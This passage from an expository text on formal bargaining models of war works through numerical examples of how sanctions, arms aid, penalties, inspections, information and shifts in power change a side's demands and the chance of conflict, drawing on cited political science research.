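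In a more realistic case, both sides dislike gambles. Suppose each side values a share at its square root and the costs are the same as in the running example, but A is much weaker, with a 15% chance of winning. A's best demand is then 0.33, and the risk of a fight is about 8%, much lower than before because a fight is itself a gamble. If an outsider helps A and raises its chance of winning to 20%, A increases its demand to 0.37, but the risk falls to about 2%.

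A can demand more and still run a lower risk of a fight. B's prospects in a fight have dropped by 0.05, so B will now give up an extra slice of the prize that is worth 0.05 to it. That slice is worth more to A than to B, because A holds little of the prize and B holds most of it. A settlement has therefore improved for A by more than 0.05, while a fight has improved by exactly 0.05, so A has more to lose from a refusal than before. A also has less to gain from pressing further, because each additional slice is worth less to A as its share grows.

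This sort of help is sure to lower the risk if the two sides value their shares in the same way, A gets less than half under the settlement, and the possible types of B are no more likely to have low costs of fighting than high ones. The direction is less certain if A already gets more than half. An extra slice is then worth less to A than to B, so the help improves a settlement for A by less than it improves a fight, which pushes A toward more risk. The declining value of each further slice still pushes A toward less risk, and either effect can be larger.

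In this example, arming the weaker side in a dispute lowers the risk of conflict even though, as people often object, it makes that side more aggressive. But the weaker side is the one making the demand here. If the stronger side makes the demand and the outsider helps the weaker side resist, the two effects again work in opposite directions, and the risk doesn't necessarily fall in the model.

### How much does the rival gain?

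A flat penalty and a shift in power both make a fight worse for B, but they differ in whether A gains from B's loss. The formula that follows is derived by extending the condition for A's best demand in the running example, with both sides risk-neutral again. It does not come from any of the works named above.

Suppose an intervention lowers B's conflict payoff by k and raises A's by αk. The number α is the rival's gain, or how much A's conflict payoff rises for each unit that B's falls. The demand at which a B with cost t is indifferent is still

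x = p + k + t,

where p is the chance of winning before the intervention. A expects p − cA + αk from a conflict. When the B at the cut-off refuses, A therefore loses

(p + k + t) − (p − cA + αk) = t + (1 − α)k + cA.

A's best cut-off is the one that solves

(1 − F(t))/f(t) = t + (1 − α)k + cA.

If α = 0, this is the condition for a flat penalty from the previous section. If α = 1, the term with k disappears and the cut-off is the same as before the intervention, so the intervention is neutral. If α is above 1, the term is negative, and A has less to lose from a refusal than before the intervention. A therefore chooses a higher cut-off, and the risk rises.

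For the uniform costs of the running example and k = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| What the intervention does to conflict payoffs | α | A's demand | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| B loses 0.1 and A also loses 0.1 | −1 | 0.65 | 12.5% |
| B loses 0.1 and A is unaffected | 0 | 0.70 | 25% |
| B loses 0.1 and A gains 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 31.25% |
| B loses 0.1 and A gains 0.1 | 1 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
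| B loses 0.1 and A gains 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.775 | 43.75% |

B loses the same amount from fighting in every row after the first, but the chance of conflict ranges from 12.5% to 43.75%. When A gains more, it demands more, and B refuses more often.

In a conflict, B loses k and A gains αk of it, so (1 − α)k is their combined loss on top of their earlier costs. An intervention lowers the risk if it increases the two sides' combined loss from fighting, but it changes only the terms if it just moves payoffs from one side to the other.

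The direction of these effects doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. A's expected payoff is now

p − cA + αk + (1 − F(t)) × (t + (1 − α)k + cA),

and the argument from the previous section applies with (1 − α)k in place of k. An intervention with α below 1 can never raise the risk, and one with α above 1 can never lower it, as long as both sides know about it and it is the same for every possible B. The size of the effect still depends on the distribution.

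There is also a limit on α. With k = 0.1 and α = 2, A's gain cancels its own cost of 0.1, so A and a B with no cost of its own would together save nothing by settling. For higher values of α, some Bs could not reach any agreement with A that both would prefer to a fight.

It also matters that A is uncertain only about B's cost. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of War*, Wittman (2009) gives both sides private information about how a war would turn out and finds that their relative costs can radically alter which types of dispute end in war. In that setting, the combined loss may not be enough to predict the risk.

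Real interventions rarely have an α of exactly 0 or 1. An arms embargo that cuts B's chance of winning by 0.05 and also adds 0.05 to its losses has α = 0.5, because A gains only from the better odds. It lowers the risk half as much as a pure penalty of the same total size. Sanctions on B that also damage A's economy if there is a war have a negative α, so they lower the risk more than sanctions that hurt B alone. Air defences for A might raise its chance of winning by 0.1 and also reduce its expected losses by 0.05. Then α = 1.5 and the risk rises, even though the outsider supplied only defensive equipment.

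The same condition covers help for B if we make k negative. Cetinyan's prediction corresponds to α = 1, where the foreign supporter takes from the state exactly what it gives to the group. A supporter might instead offer the rebels money or a refuge across the border, which makes rebellion less costly for them without improving their odds. If this is worth 0.05 to the group and takes nothing from the state, the state lowers its demand from 0.65 to 0.625, and the risk rises from 37.5% to 43.75%. Or the supporter might promise retaliation that hurts the state more than it helps the group. The risk then falls, and the group still gets better terms. A study that records only whether a group had foreign support would therefore average together support that raises the risk and support that lowers it.

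## When can a higher cost make conflict more likely?

In the running example, a flat penalty on B never raises the risk of conflict as long as A knows the size of the penalty and it hurts every possible B equally. Sanctions rarely meet either condition. They hurt some countries much more than others, and the target usually knows better than its rival how much it could withstand.

A penalty that doesn't meet these conditions can make conflict more likely, even if A gains nothing from B's losses and neither side arms or strikes early. It can leave A less sure of what B would accept, or give B a reason to hide that it is ready to fight.

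### Penalties that multiply hidden costs

In the running example, cB is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, A demands 0.65 and the risk is 37.5%. Suppose an outsider threatens a proportional penalty, with sanctions that would double whatever B loses by fighting. A now considers B's cost equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so A's condition becomes 0.8 − t = t + 0.1, which gives t = 0.35. A therefore demands 0.85, which raises the risk that B refuses to 0.35/0.8 = 43.75%.

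These sanctions add 0.2 to B's cost on average. A flat penalty of 0.2 would lead A to demand 0.75 and would cut the risk to 12.5%.

The difference comes from how widely B's possible costs vary. The flat penalty puts B's cost between 0.2 and 0.6. Widening that range to between 0 and 0.8, with the average still at 0.4, raises the risk from 12.5% to 43.75%. With the narrower range, A could safely demand 0.70, because even a B with the lowest cost would accept that. With the wider range, the safe demand falls to 0.50, while the Bs with the highest costs would concede more than before. A therefore has less to gain from playing safe and more to gain from a larger demand that B might reject.

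Sanctions like these can even create a risk where there was none. Suppose B's cost is either 0 or 0.2, with equal odds, and A's cost is 0.3. If A demands 0.70, B has a 50% chance of refusing, and A expects 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45. A does better with the safe demand of 0.50, so there is no conflict. If sanctions double B's cost, it becomes either 0 or 0.4. A can then demand 0.90 and expect 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. This is more than the safe demand gives, so A demands 0.90, and the risk of conflict rises from zero to 50%.

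Malone and Spaniel reexamine the link between opportunity costs and war in *The Uncertainty Trade-off* (2019). The calculations here extend the running example and do not come from that article.

They also hold for other distributions. Suppose the penalty multiplies B's cost by m, and let s be what the B at the cut-off would have lost without the penalty. The risk is F(s), and A's best demand satisfies

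(1 − F(s))/f(s) = s + cA/m.

The penalty appears only in the last term, where it makes A's cost count for less. Doubling B's costs therefore has the same effect on the risk as halving A's. We already know that a higher cost for A never raises the risk, so a higher m never lowers it. If B's cost follows the exponential distribution used earlier, doubling it raises the risk from 39% to 53%.

The pattern breaks once A demands the whole prize, because A then cannot ask for more.

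| B's costs multiplied by | A's demand | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 43.75% |
| 2.75 | 1.00 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 31.25% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 15.6% |

The risk returns to its original level only when the sanctions multiply B's costs by about 3.3. Very harsh sanctions can therefore prevent some conflicts that mild ones would make more likely, but any B that settles has to give up everything.

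If fighting becomes twice as costly for both sides, perhaps because weapons have become more destructive, A demands 0.80 and the risk stays at exactly 37.5%. The average loss from conflict therefore doubles. By contrast, a flat penalty of 0.1 on each side cuts the risk to 12.5%.

### Why higher stakes can have the opposite effect

Malone and Spaniel's later paper, *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War* (2021), seems to suggest the opposite. According to *High Stakes Can Reduce War Risk*, a summary of that paper, war can become less likely when states value the prize more highly, provided one state is uncertain about its opponent's material costs of fighting. A higher valuation makes those costs smaller relative to the stakes, so we might have expected more fighting.

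The two ideas are consistent because cB is B's material cost divided by what the prize is worth to B. If B comes to care twice as much about the prize, the range of cB halves to between 0 and 0.2. A's condition becomes 0.2 − t = t + 0.1, so A demands 0.55 and the risk falls to 25%. B is more willing to fight over any given demand, but A has less to gain from a bold demand and makes a much safer one. The summary describes the same mechanism, in which reservation values move closer together and safer offers become more attractive.

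A proportional penalty widens the spread of B's possible reservation values, while a higher valuation narrows it. In this example, the change in the spread affects the risk more than the change in the average cost does. The result also depends on only B's valuation rising. If A's valuation also doubles, A's cost relative to the prize halves too, and the risk returns to 37.5%.

### What A doesn't know about a penalty

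Real sanctions probably impose both a flat loss and a proportional one. A ban on imports hurts any target, but it does more harm to a country with no stockpiles or other suppliers, and such a country would also suffer more in a war. If sanctions multiply B's costs by m and also add a flat loss k, the last term in A's condition becomes (cA + k)/m. The risk falls only if k is larger than (m − 1) × cA. In the running example, sanctions that double B's costs must also add a flat loss of more than 0.1 to reduce the risk.

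How much a penalty hurts can also depend on how secure a leader is, which outsiders find hard to observe. A leader who could lose office over a recession may be unable to bear sanctions that a secure one would ignore. *Uncertain Leaders Invite Sanctions*, a summary of a 2015 article by Spaniel and Bradley Smith, reports that this uncertainty can lead rivals to impose sanctions when they might otherwise have settled.

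A may also be unsure whether the outsider will carry out its threat. Suppose the outsider has told B whether it will impose a penalty of 0.4 or do nothing, and A thinks the two are equally likely. For A, B's total cost could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, as it was when sanctions doubled B's costs, so the risk is again 43.75%. If A had also been told, the risk would be zero with the penalty and 37.5% without it, or 18.75% on average. If neither side knew, both would treat the threat as an expected loss of 0.2 for B, and the risk would be 12.5%.

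In this model, uncertainty about a penalty therefore doesn't raise the risk of conflict when both sides share it, but does when B knows more than A. Mixing up these two cases may explain why some findings about uncertainty and war seem to conflict. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire* (2017) describes research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who argue that uncertainty about how a war would end makes war less likely once we count the other states that might join. Both sides can be equally uncertain about who will join, and if they dislike gambles, that shared uncertainty makes fighting less attractive to both.

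Private information affects the risk of war differently. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024), a government divides resources with a group that might rebel and whose military strength is uncertain. The government can guarantee peace with large enough transfers. Once it stops guaranteeing peace, more uncertainty makes war more likely, and the risk climbs steeply in the paper's simulation. The group still gains from the uncertainty, because the uncertainty gets it better terms when there is no war.

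In the running example, B also benefits when A doesn't know its costs. Without a penalty, B gets 0.38 on average, but it would get only 0.30 if A could see its costs. If sanctions double those costs, the two figures fall to 0.23 and 0.16, so B still does better when A has to guess. States may even create this uncertainty themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* examines models in which two states start with no private information and then choose how much to invest in their militaries. They have reasons to keep each other guessing about the results, although this creates a risk of war.

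A rise in one side's costs may lead its rival to test it by force. Atkinson, Jackson and Williford (2019), in *Rivalry, Uncertainty, and Militarized Compellent Threats*, argue that states in long rivalries periodically become unsure whether the opponent is still willing to bear the costs of the rivalry, and that they use military threats to find out. New sanctions could well raise that doubt, and the rival might then threaten the sanctioned state even if the sanctions are meant to prevent a confrontation.

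### When a penalty makes it costly to look tough

So far B has had no way to show A that its costs are low. States can show this by, for example, moving troops to a border, but this can also alarm outsiders. Wolford (2020), in *War and diplomacy on the world stage*, analyses this problem with three actors. One state knows how willing it is to fight, but its enemy does not. A third party may oppose the state diplomatically, which would raise the state's costs of war. The state can avoid this opposition by convincing the third party that it is restrained, but behaviour that looks restrained may also lead the enemy to think the state won't fight.

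Wolford finds that the threat of opposition discourages risky bluffing when that opposition would raise the costs of war only modestly. A state that bluffs may end up at war, and the opposition would make that war more costly. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* shows that if the opposition would raise the costs a lot, states may instead hide their willingness to fight in order to keep diplomatic support. They accept a higher risk of war even though they could have sent a credible signal.

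A simplified version shows why a state might do this. Suppose B's own cost of fighting is zero. B can prove this to A by mobilising its army, but it will then lose a further k if there is a war. Suppose also that once A knows B's costs, the two sides split the saving from peace evenly, which gives B 0.55 − k/2. If B doesn't mobilise, A makes its usual demand of 0.65, and B refuses and fights for an expected 0.5. Mobilising is therefore better for B only if k is below 0.1. If k is larger, B doesn't mobilise and the two sides go to war.

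The penalty causes trouble in this example because it depends on whether B mobilised. If the penalty k applied in any war, fighting without mobilising would give B only 0.5 − k, which is always worse than the 0.55 − k/2 it would get by mobilising and settling. A third party that punishes states that prepare openly more harshly than those that seemed peaceful until the war began gives states a reason to hide their intentions.

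War is also more likely in Wolford's model when third parties believe the state is generally restrained. This may be because such a state can keep its supporters just by staying quiet, so it has less need to risk a signal.

Diplomatic support can also go to the side making the demands. If an international organisation approves A's use of force, A may face less criticism and fewer reprisals. Suppose this cuts A's cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.05. A then raises its demand from 0.65 to 0.675, and the risk rises from 37.5% to 43.75%. If the organisation gives its approval before A has settled on its demands, A may therefore ask for more.

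### Does better information prevent this?

When outsiders tell A more about B, A's demands also change, and this can leave the risk of conflict higher than before. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) analyzes a case where A is unsure of its chance of winning, p, but B knows it. At first A thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It then gets one noisy piece of news, such as the result of a skirmish, which is good with probability p and bad otherwise.

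Let C be the two sides' combined cost of war. Without any news, the risk of war is 1 − C. After bad news it is

1 − 4C²

as long as C is below one half, and zero otherwise. After good news it is

(√(1 + C²) − C)²

unless A's demand has reached the whole prize. If war would cost each side 0.1, C is 0.2 and the results are as follows.

| News about A's chance of winning | A's demand | Chance of war |
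|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 80% |
| Bad | 0.70 | 84% |
| Good | 0.92 | 67% |

After bad news, A asks for a good deal less, but B is still more likely to refuse, because the news means that B is probably strong and A would have to give up even more to offset that. Both kinds of news leave A less uncertain, in that the variance of its belief falls by a third. Fey points out that A's demand depends on how likely B is to be at the edge of refusing, which can rise even while the variance falls.

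In this model, bad news raises the risk when the combined cost is below a quarter of the prize. Good news raises it when the combined cost is above three quarters of the prize and A's own cost is at least a quarter of the prize. Fey shows that for any fixed number of reports, there are costs at which the risk will very probably be higher than if A had heard nothing. But for any given costs, the risk eventually goes to zero as reports accumulate.

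Information can still lower the risk of war on average. Good and bad news are equally likely at the start, so in the example the average risk is about 76% with one piece of news and 80% without it. Averaging Fey's formulas shows that one piece of news always lowers the overall risk unless war would cost the two sides together about nine tenths of the prize or more. A mediator who passes on accurate information may therefore make a particular crisis worse and still prevent wars on average. Fey thinks these opposite effects may explain why empirical studies of battles and peace settlements have had mixed results.

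Better information can help more reliably when the sides can't change their demands. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), two parties hold out until one concedes or a disaster hurts them both, and each may be unsure how much it would gain by prevailing. The terms of a concession are fixed, so a party that learns it has a lot to gain can hold out longer but can't ask for more. Other parties learn that they have little to gain and concede sooner. These earlier concessions matter more because a single concession ends the confrontation.

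### What an outsider would have to make public

An outsider that wants its penalty to reduce A's uncertainty should first fix the size of the loss, for instance by having B place money in escrow that it forfeits if it attacks. Under a trade ban, A has to guess how well B could cope without the goods. Even a fixed sum is only approximately a flat penalty, because A may not know how much B values the money compared with the prize. But it should leave A with less to guess than a measure whose damage depends on B's hidden stockpiles or on how secure its leader is.

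The outsider would also have to publish what triggers the penalty and who decides whether to impose it. The trigger should be the attack itself, so that B can show its resolve without being penalized. If a vote or a court decides, both sides should be able to see the rules, and the outsider shouldn't privately assure B about how strictly it will apply them. As the example with the 0.4 penalty showed, informing neither side is safer than informing only B.

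If the only available penalty would hurt some targets more than others, the outsider can publish an estimate of the damage. Suppose that sanctions would double B's costs, and that an accurate report shows only whether B would lose more or less than 0.4. If B would lose less, A demands 0.65 and the risk is 37.5%. If B would lose more, A demands 0.90 and B always accepts. Sanctions alone would raise the risk from 37.5% to 43.75%, but with even this rough report they lower it to an average of 18.75%. B won't want to help with the report, though, because if it shows that B is vulnerable, B will have to give up nearly everything.

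Threatening A instead avoids most of these difficulties, because A knows its own costs. Even a penalty that doubles A's costs doesn't make A less certain about B, so it lowers the risk just as a flat penalty does. But the outsider must know which side will make the demands, and in some disputes both sides make them.

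## What changes when the sides can arm in advance or strike early?

The calculations so far are based on each side's strength being fixed before bargaining starts. But outsiders often announce a penalty or a promise of help long before a crisis. The sides then have time to buy weapons, start a dispute, or attack before the balance shifts against them, and these responses can reverse the effect the measure would have in a single crisis.

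### Arming in secret

*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds one step to the usual model. B decides whether to arm before A makes its offer, and A can't see that decision.

For example, suppose an armed B would win a war with probability 0.4, and the war would destroy 20% of the prize. B then expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from fighting. If B were unarmed, it would win with probability 0.125 and the war would destroy only 4% of the prize, so B would expect 0.125 × 0.96 = 0.12. Arming costs B 0.1.

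A has two sensible options. It can offer B 0.32, which B accepts whether or not it has armed, or 0.12, which B accepts only if it is unarmed. If B is unarmed, A gets 0.2 more from the low offer than from the high one. If B is armed, it rejects the low offer and fights, and A gets 0.2 less than it would have from the high offer, because the war destroys that much of the prize.

B can't arm every time, because A would then always make the generous offer and B could secretly skip the expense. It can't stay unarmed every time either, because A would always make the low offer and arming would pay. The only stable outcome is one in which each side keeps the other guessing. Here B arms half the time and A makes the low offer half the time. War breaks out when an armed B gets the low offer, so the risk is 25%. (Nobody has to toss a coin for this. B might, for instance, invest in weapons that work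 only half the time.)

In general, let S and W be what an armed and an unarmed B expect from war, D the share of the prize that a war with an armed B destroys, and g the cost of arming. As long as g is less than S − W, B arms with probability (S − W)/(D + S − W), A makes the low offer with probability g/(S − W), and the chance of war is

g/(D + S − W).

An outsider can change any of these numbers.

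| Outside measure | B arms | A makes the low offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Arming costs 0.15 instead of 0.10 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Arming costs more than 0.20 | never | always | 0 |
| War destroys half as much | 70% | 42% | 30% |
| Help adds 0.1 to B's odds, armed or not | 48% | 54% | 26% |
| Help adds 0.1 only if B is armed | 58% | 36% | 21% |
| Help adds 0.1 only if B is unarmed | 34% | 96% | 33% |

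More expensive weapons raise the risk because of how A responds. If B armed less often, A would always make the low offer, and arming would again be worthwhile for B even at the higher price. B therefore ends up arming as often as before, but it gets the low offer more often. Only an armed B fights, so the extra wars are also the destructive kind. An embargo that makes weapons more expensive but still obtainable can be worse than no embargo, while one that keeps B from obtaining them brings peace.

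By the same reasoning, cheaper weapons lower the risk, and Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that discounted American arms sales to Taiwan may promote peace. The model doesn't fit that case well, because it requires A to be unsure whether B has armed, but newspapers report the sales.

Making war less destructive, for instance by promising aid for reconstruction, gives B more to gain from arming and less to lose from a fight. A responds by making the generous offer more often, but not often enough to offset the extra arming. The aid doesn't reduce the two sides' combined loss from arms and war, which in this model always equals the cost of arming (0.1 here). When war destroys half as much, more weapons and more wars use up the whole saving. B gains from the aid (0.26 on average instead of 0.22), and A loses as much as B gains. The calculation leaves out civilians, who are usually the reason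 for the aid.

### Why fewer weapons can mean more wars

In the last row of the table, B arms 34% of the time, down from 50% without help, but the risk of war rises from 25% to 33%.

An example with a fixed rate of arming shows how this can happen. Without outside help, A makes the generous offer whenever B is more likely than not to be armed. If 55% of possible Bs are armed, A makes that offer and there is no war. If only 45% are armed, A gambles on the low offer, and the risk of war rises to 45%. A is about equally unsure in both cases, but at 45% it would rather risk a war than concede too much to an unarmed B. If arming becomes rarer, the risk falls too, reaching 5% when 5% of Bs are armed. Partial disarmament can therefore be more dangerous than either no disarmament or nearly complete disarmament.

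Help for an unarmed B has a similar effect when B can choose whether to arm. B gains less from arming, so it arms only if it expects A to make the low offer almost every time. A does so because it now meets an armed B less often.

The effect can be larger when both sides arm in secret, as in the model in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013). Suppose a war destroys 20% of the prize, an armed side beats an unarmed one with probability 0.875, and the sides use the most peaceful way of bargaining open to them. If each side is armed with probability 70%, they never fight. At 60%, they fight when both are armed, which is 36% of the time. At 40%, they fight unless both are unarmed, which is 64% of the time. At 10%, they fight 19% of the time.

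The same paper finds that direct peace talks lower the risk of war for any given level of arms but can make arming more attractive, because an armed side is less likely to end up fighting. In some cases the talks raise the overall risk. A mediator whose only aim is to settle the dispute at hand can avoid this, even with no information or money of its own.

Inspections lower the risk in the model where only B arms. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of revealing whether B has armed, the risk falls from 25% to 12.5%, and at one in two it reaches zero. But the inspections don't reduce arming. If they succeed more than half the time, B actually does best to arm every time, because an unarmed B would probably have to accept 0.12. (The paper states that the rate of arming stays the same, but above that point B is no longer indifferent between arming and not arming.)

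### Does expected help embolden the side it protects?

Kuperman, in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), argues that the prospect of foreign help causes some rebellions and some of the massacres that follow them. The term moral hazard comes from insurance. A driver insured against theft may park somewhere cheaper and less secure, so insurance can lead to more thefts.

In Kuperman's account, most mass violence by states against minorities is retaliation after some members of the group take up arms. Few groups take that risk. In 1995 data he cites, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were fighting a substantial rebellion. The hope of rescue makes rebellion look less dangerous and more likely to succeed, so some leaders take risks they would otherwise avoid. Others attack officials to provoke reprisals against their own people, which they hope will bring outsiders in. The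 outsiders often arrive too late to protect the civilians.

Kuperman's two cases are Bosnia and Kosovo. In 1998, while trying to calm the violence in Kosovo, NATO said it did not want to serve as the rebels' air force, but he thinks it ended up doing so. Two cases can show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it matters.

Cetinyan's model, in which outside support changes only the terms, is the obvious reply, although it doesn't cover help that only lowers the rebels' costs of fighting. Kuperman also asks why a prospect of intervention strong enough to start a rebellion doesn't stop the state from retaliating. He suggests that each side may read an uncertain prospect in its own favour, or that the state may want to deter other groups from rebelling. Cetinyan's model includes neither possibility, so the two accounts may be right about different conflicts.

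Insurers face moral hazard because they can't watch how careful their customers are. Rebellions happen in public, so outsiders could in principle refuse to help a group that started the violence. But they can't easily see who armed beforehand or who staged a provocation.

Even with hidden arming, help that adds 0.1 to B's odds whether or not B has armed raises the risk only from 25% to 26% in the example above, which is close to Cetinyan's result. The risk rises much more if the help goes mainly to groups that haven't armed, as it tends to when outsiders want to protect the weakest. The risk falls if the help works best for groups that have armed. Military advisers, for instance, may be more useful to a well-equipped force.

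Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, find that expected intervention does less harm if the third party is fairly neutral and if decision makers face other costs. The second condition fits the earlier result that a penalty on the side making the demands lowers the risk and improves the other side's terms. But Meirowitz and colleagues point out that the third party in Kydd and Straus's model can't improve the rebels' odds, lower their costs of war or affect their decision to arm. The model therefore can't show whether arming or subsidising a group emboldens it.

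Refusing to help can also be dangerous. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) describes a problem of insufficient deterrence, in which conflict starts because no one expects an outsider to intervene. It suggests that intervening at random may sometimes be best, since a predictable policy can encourage one side or the other to attack. As with an uncertain penalty, this would be safe only if the outsider kept both sides equally unsure whether it would intervene.

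### When costlier wars bring bigger mobilisations

States also arm openly, partly to frighten the other side. Slantchev's *Military Threats* models a challenger that may dispute the status quo and a defender that may mobilise in response or give way. Mobilising is expensive, but it improves the defender's odds and shows that the defender is serious.

In his simulations, war is less likely when its costs are high for both sides than when they are low for both. But raising only the challenger's costs can make war more likely. In one simulation, where the balance of power strongly favours the challenger, this increases the risk of war from 7% to 24%.

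When its costs are higher, the challenger starts fewer disputes, and a dispute in which the defender mobilises is less likely to end in war. But because mobilising has become safer, a weak defender that used to give way now resists much more often, which raises the risk of war by more than the other two effects lower it. A flat, public penalty could never raise the risk in the running example, because A could adjust the size of its demand, whereas Slantchev's challenger can only press its claim or back down. The result also requires a very weak defender, and over most of the range a higher cost for the challenger lowers the risk.

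Even where peace becomes more likely, it may cost more, because an opponent that fears war is easier to intimidate and the defender therefore finds it worthwhile to mobilise more forces. Slantchev illustrates this with the standoff between India and Pakistan after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001. India mobilised more than half a million troops, at a cost of £1.1 billion. About a million soldiers faced each other along the border, compared with about 35,000 used by the two countries in the Kargil War of 1999. The standoff ended without a war, and a ceasefire followed in 2003. Slantchev argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had raised India's costs of war, which is consistent with a large mobilisation and a low risk of war. But a single crisis can't show that the risk was low.

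### Fighting now to avoid bargaining later from weakness

Some outside measures weaken a country slowly. A ban on selling it machine tools, spare parts or advanced computer chips may have little effect this year but leave it with a weaker army in ten years. If the country expects this, it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Suppose that B is the country in decline. Let p1 be its chance of winning today and p2 its chance later (these are B's chances, whereas p was A's). There are two periods, and in each of them the prize is worth 1. B counts the second period at a weight of δ, so with δ = 0.9 a gain later is worth 90% of the same gain today. A war costs B an amount c once, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. If B fights today, it expects

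p1(1 + δ) − c.

If B waits, the most that A can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period A will be stronger and will offer B only what B could then expect from a war, p2 − c. The best that B can get from peace is therefore

1 + δ(p2 − c).

B fights today if the first amount is larger, which rearranges to

p1 + δ(p1 − p2) > 1 + (1 − δ)c.

This is the condition from *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011), rewritten in terms of the declining side's chances. It defines precisely when power shifts too far and too fast in Powell's sense, which is when what B could win by fighting now plus what A will be able to insist on later exceeds the total there is to divide. A can't prevent this by promising B better terms later, because A would have no reason to keep the promise.

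With p1 = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, B expects 1.23 from fighting today. If its chance of winning will later fall to 0.4, B can get up to 1.27 from peace, so the two sides can reach a deal. If a ban on key imports will instead lower that chance to 0.3, B can get at most 1.18 from peace, so it attacks.

An outsider who raises the cost of war, c, to 0.2 does not prevent the attack. The increase lowers what B expects from fighting to 1.13, but it also lowers the most B can get from peace to 1.09, because A will use B's higher cost of war to demand more in the second period. A lasting increase in c affects the condition for peace only through (1 − δ)c, so with δ = 0.9 only a tenth of the increase helps to meet it.

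The timing of the penalty makes a large difference, as the same calculation shows when the cost of war differs between the two periods.

| B's later chance of winning | Cost of war today | Cost of war later | Fighting today | Best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.27 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.18 | War |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.13 | 1.09 | War |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.18 | Peace |
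| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.23 | 1.18 | War |

A penalty that applies only to an attack today prevents the war that a permanent penalty doesn't. A penalty that starts later can cause a war by giving B a reason to fight before it takes effect. Governments that phase in sanctions to soften the shock run this risk.

Very large permanent penalties do prevent the war. A can't leave B with less than nothing, so once c exceeds p2, raising c further makes fighting today worse for B without making peace any worse. With p2 = 0.3, there is no war once c passes 0.33.

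The condition also assumes A will dictate the terms in the second period. If the two sides instead split the saving from peace evenly, and war costs each of them 0.1, B would get 0.3 later rather than 0.2. Peace could then give B up to 1.27, and even the fall to 0.3 wouldn't lead to war. An outsider that weakens B could therefore lower the danger by making sure B still has a say in later negotiations.

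### Bargaining over strength itself

If A's future strength makes B attack, A could give some of it up. Chadefaux proves that in the two-period model, war never happens if the sides can bargain over the sources of their power as well as the prize. In the example, A would only have to accept limits that keep B's later chance of winning above about 0.36.

States sometimes make such bargains. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and in 1987 it agreed with the United States to give up a whole class of nuclear missiles. But Chadefaux lists several reasons these bargains can be hard to reach, including third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of separating what makes a state powerful from what it values for other reasons. A country that gives up weapons to reassure one neighbour may be exposed to another, and one that closes factories to limit its army also becomes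 poorer.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem over a much shorter time, because a side that decides to negotiate gives its rival the chance to attack first. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.6. Each side then expects 0.6 from attacking first, before costs, which adds up to 1.2 when there is only 1 to divide. If war costs them 0.15 in total, they still expect 1.05, so no deal can satisfy both. An ordinary penalty does help here. Adding 0.05 to either side's cost of attacking makes a deal possible, and a larger penalty leaves room for error. The sides can also reduce the advantage itself. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered his troops to stay ten kilometres back from the German border, although this didn't prevent the war.

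### When nobody can be sure that power is shifting

In the two-period model, power shifts without either side choosing it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment. If a rival can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the rival can't observe it perfectly, a state may be tempted to build up in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

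Inspections therefore work differently here than in the model of secret arming. In that model, A couldn't attack before B's weapons were ready, so reliable inspections led B to arm every time. When a rival can attack before the weapons are ready, being seen to arm is dangerous, so inspections can stop a side from arming.

A state that isn't arming may be unable to avert war by making concessions to a rival that suspects it of arming. The following calculation extends the two-period example and doesn't come from Debs and Monteiro. B's chance of winning is again 0.7 and will fall to 0.3 only if A is arming. War costs each side 0.1. If B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is arming, it needs about 0.91 of the prize today to make waiting as good as fighting. An A that isn't arming would get 0.45 over the two periods by conceding that much and 0.47 from a war, so it refuses. An A that is arming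 would concede it because it expects to recover the loss later, so the concession can't prove that A isn't arming. B therefore attacks whether or not A is arming. If B thought the chance was 50%, it would accept 0.87, an A that isn't arming would concede that much, and there would be no war.

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they suspected it of developing weapons of mass destruction, but they found no active programmes. An outsider that wants to prevent this kind of war can do more by making military investment visible than by raising the cost of fighting.

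Some uncertainty about future power can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* notes that models of preventive war usually assume that states know what shifts in power are coming, but in practice states have to estimate them from past and present capabilities. When the paper's model includes this uncertainty, shifts in power still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. One reason is that an uncertain state may choose to wait. In the paper's example, B attacks if it is sure that its chance of winning will fall to 0.3, but waits if it thinks 0.3 and 0.5 are equally likely, because it then expects 0.4 on average.

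## What does the record of trade, sanctions and outside support show?

The models give different predictions about what happens when an outsider raises one side's costs of fighting, and data on real disputes could in principle show which predictions are right. As the running example shows, a study would have to record both how much A demands and how often the dispute ends in fighting.

| What the outsider does | A's demand | Chance of conflict |
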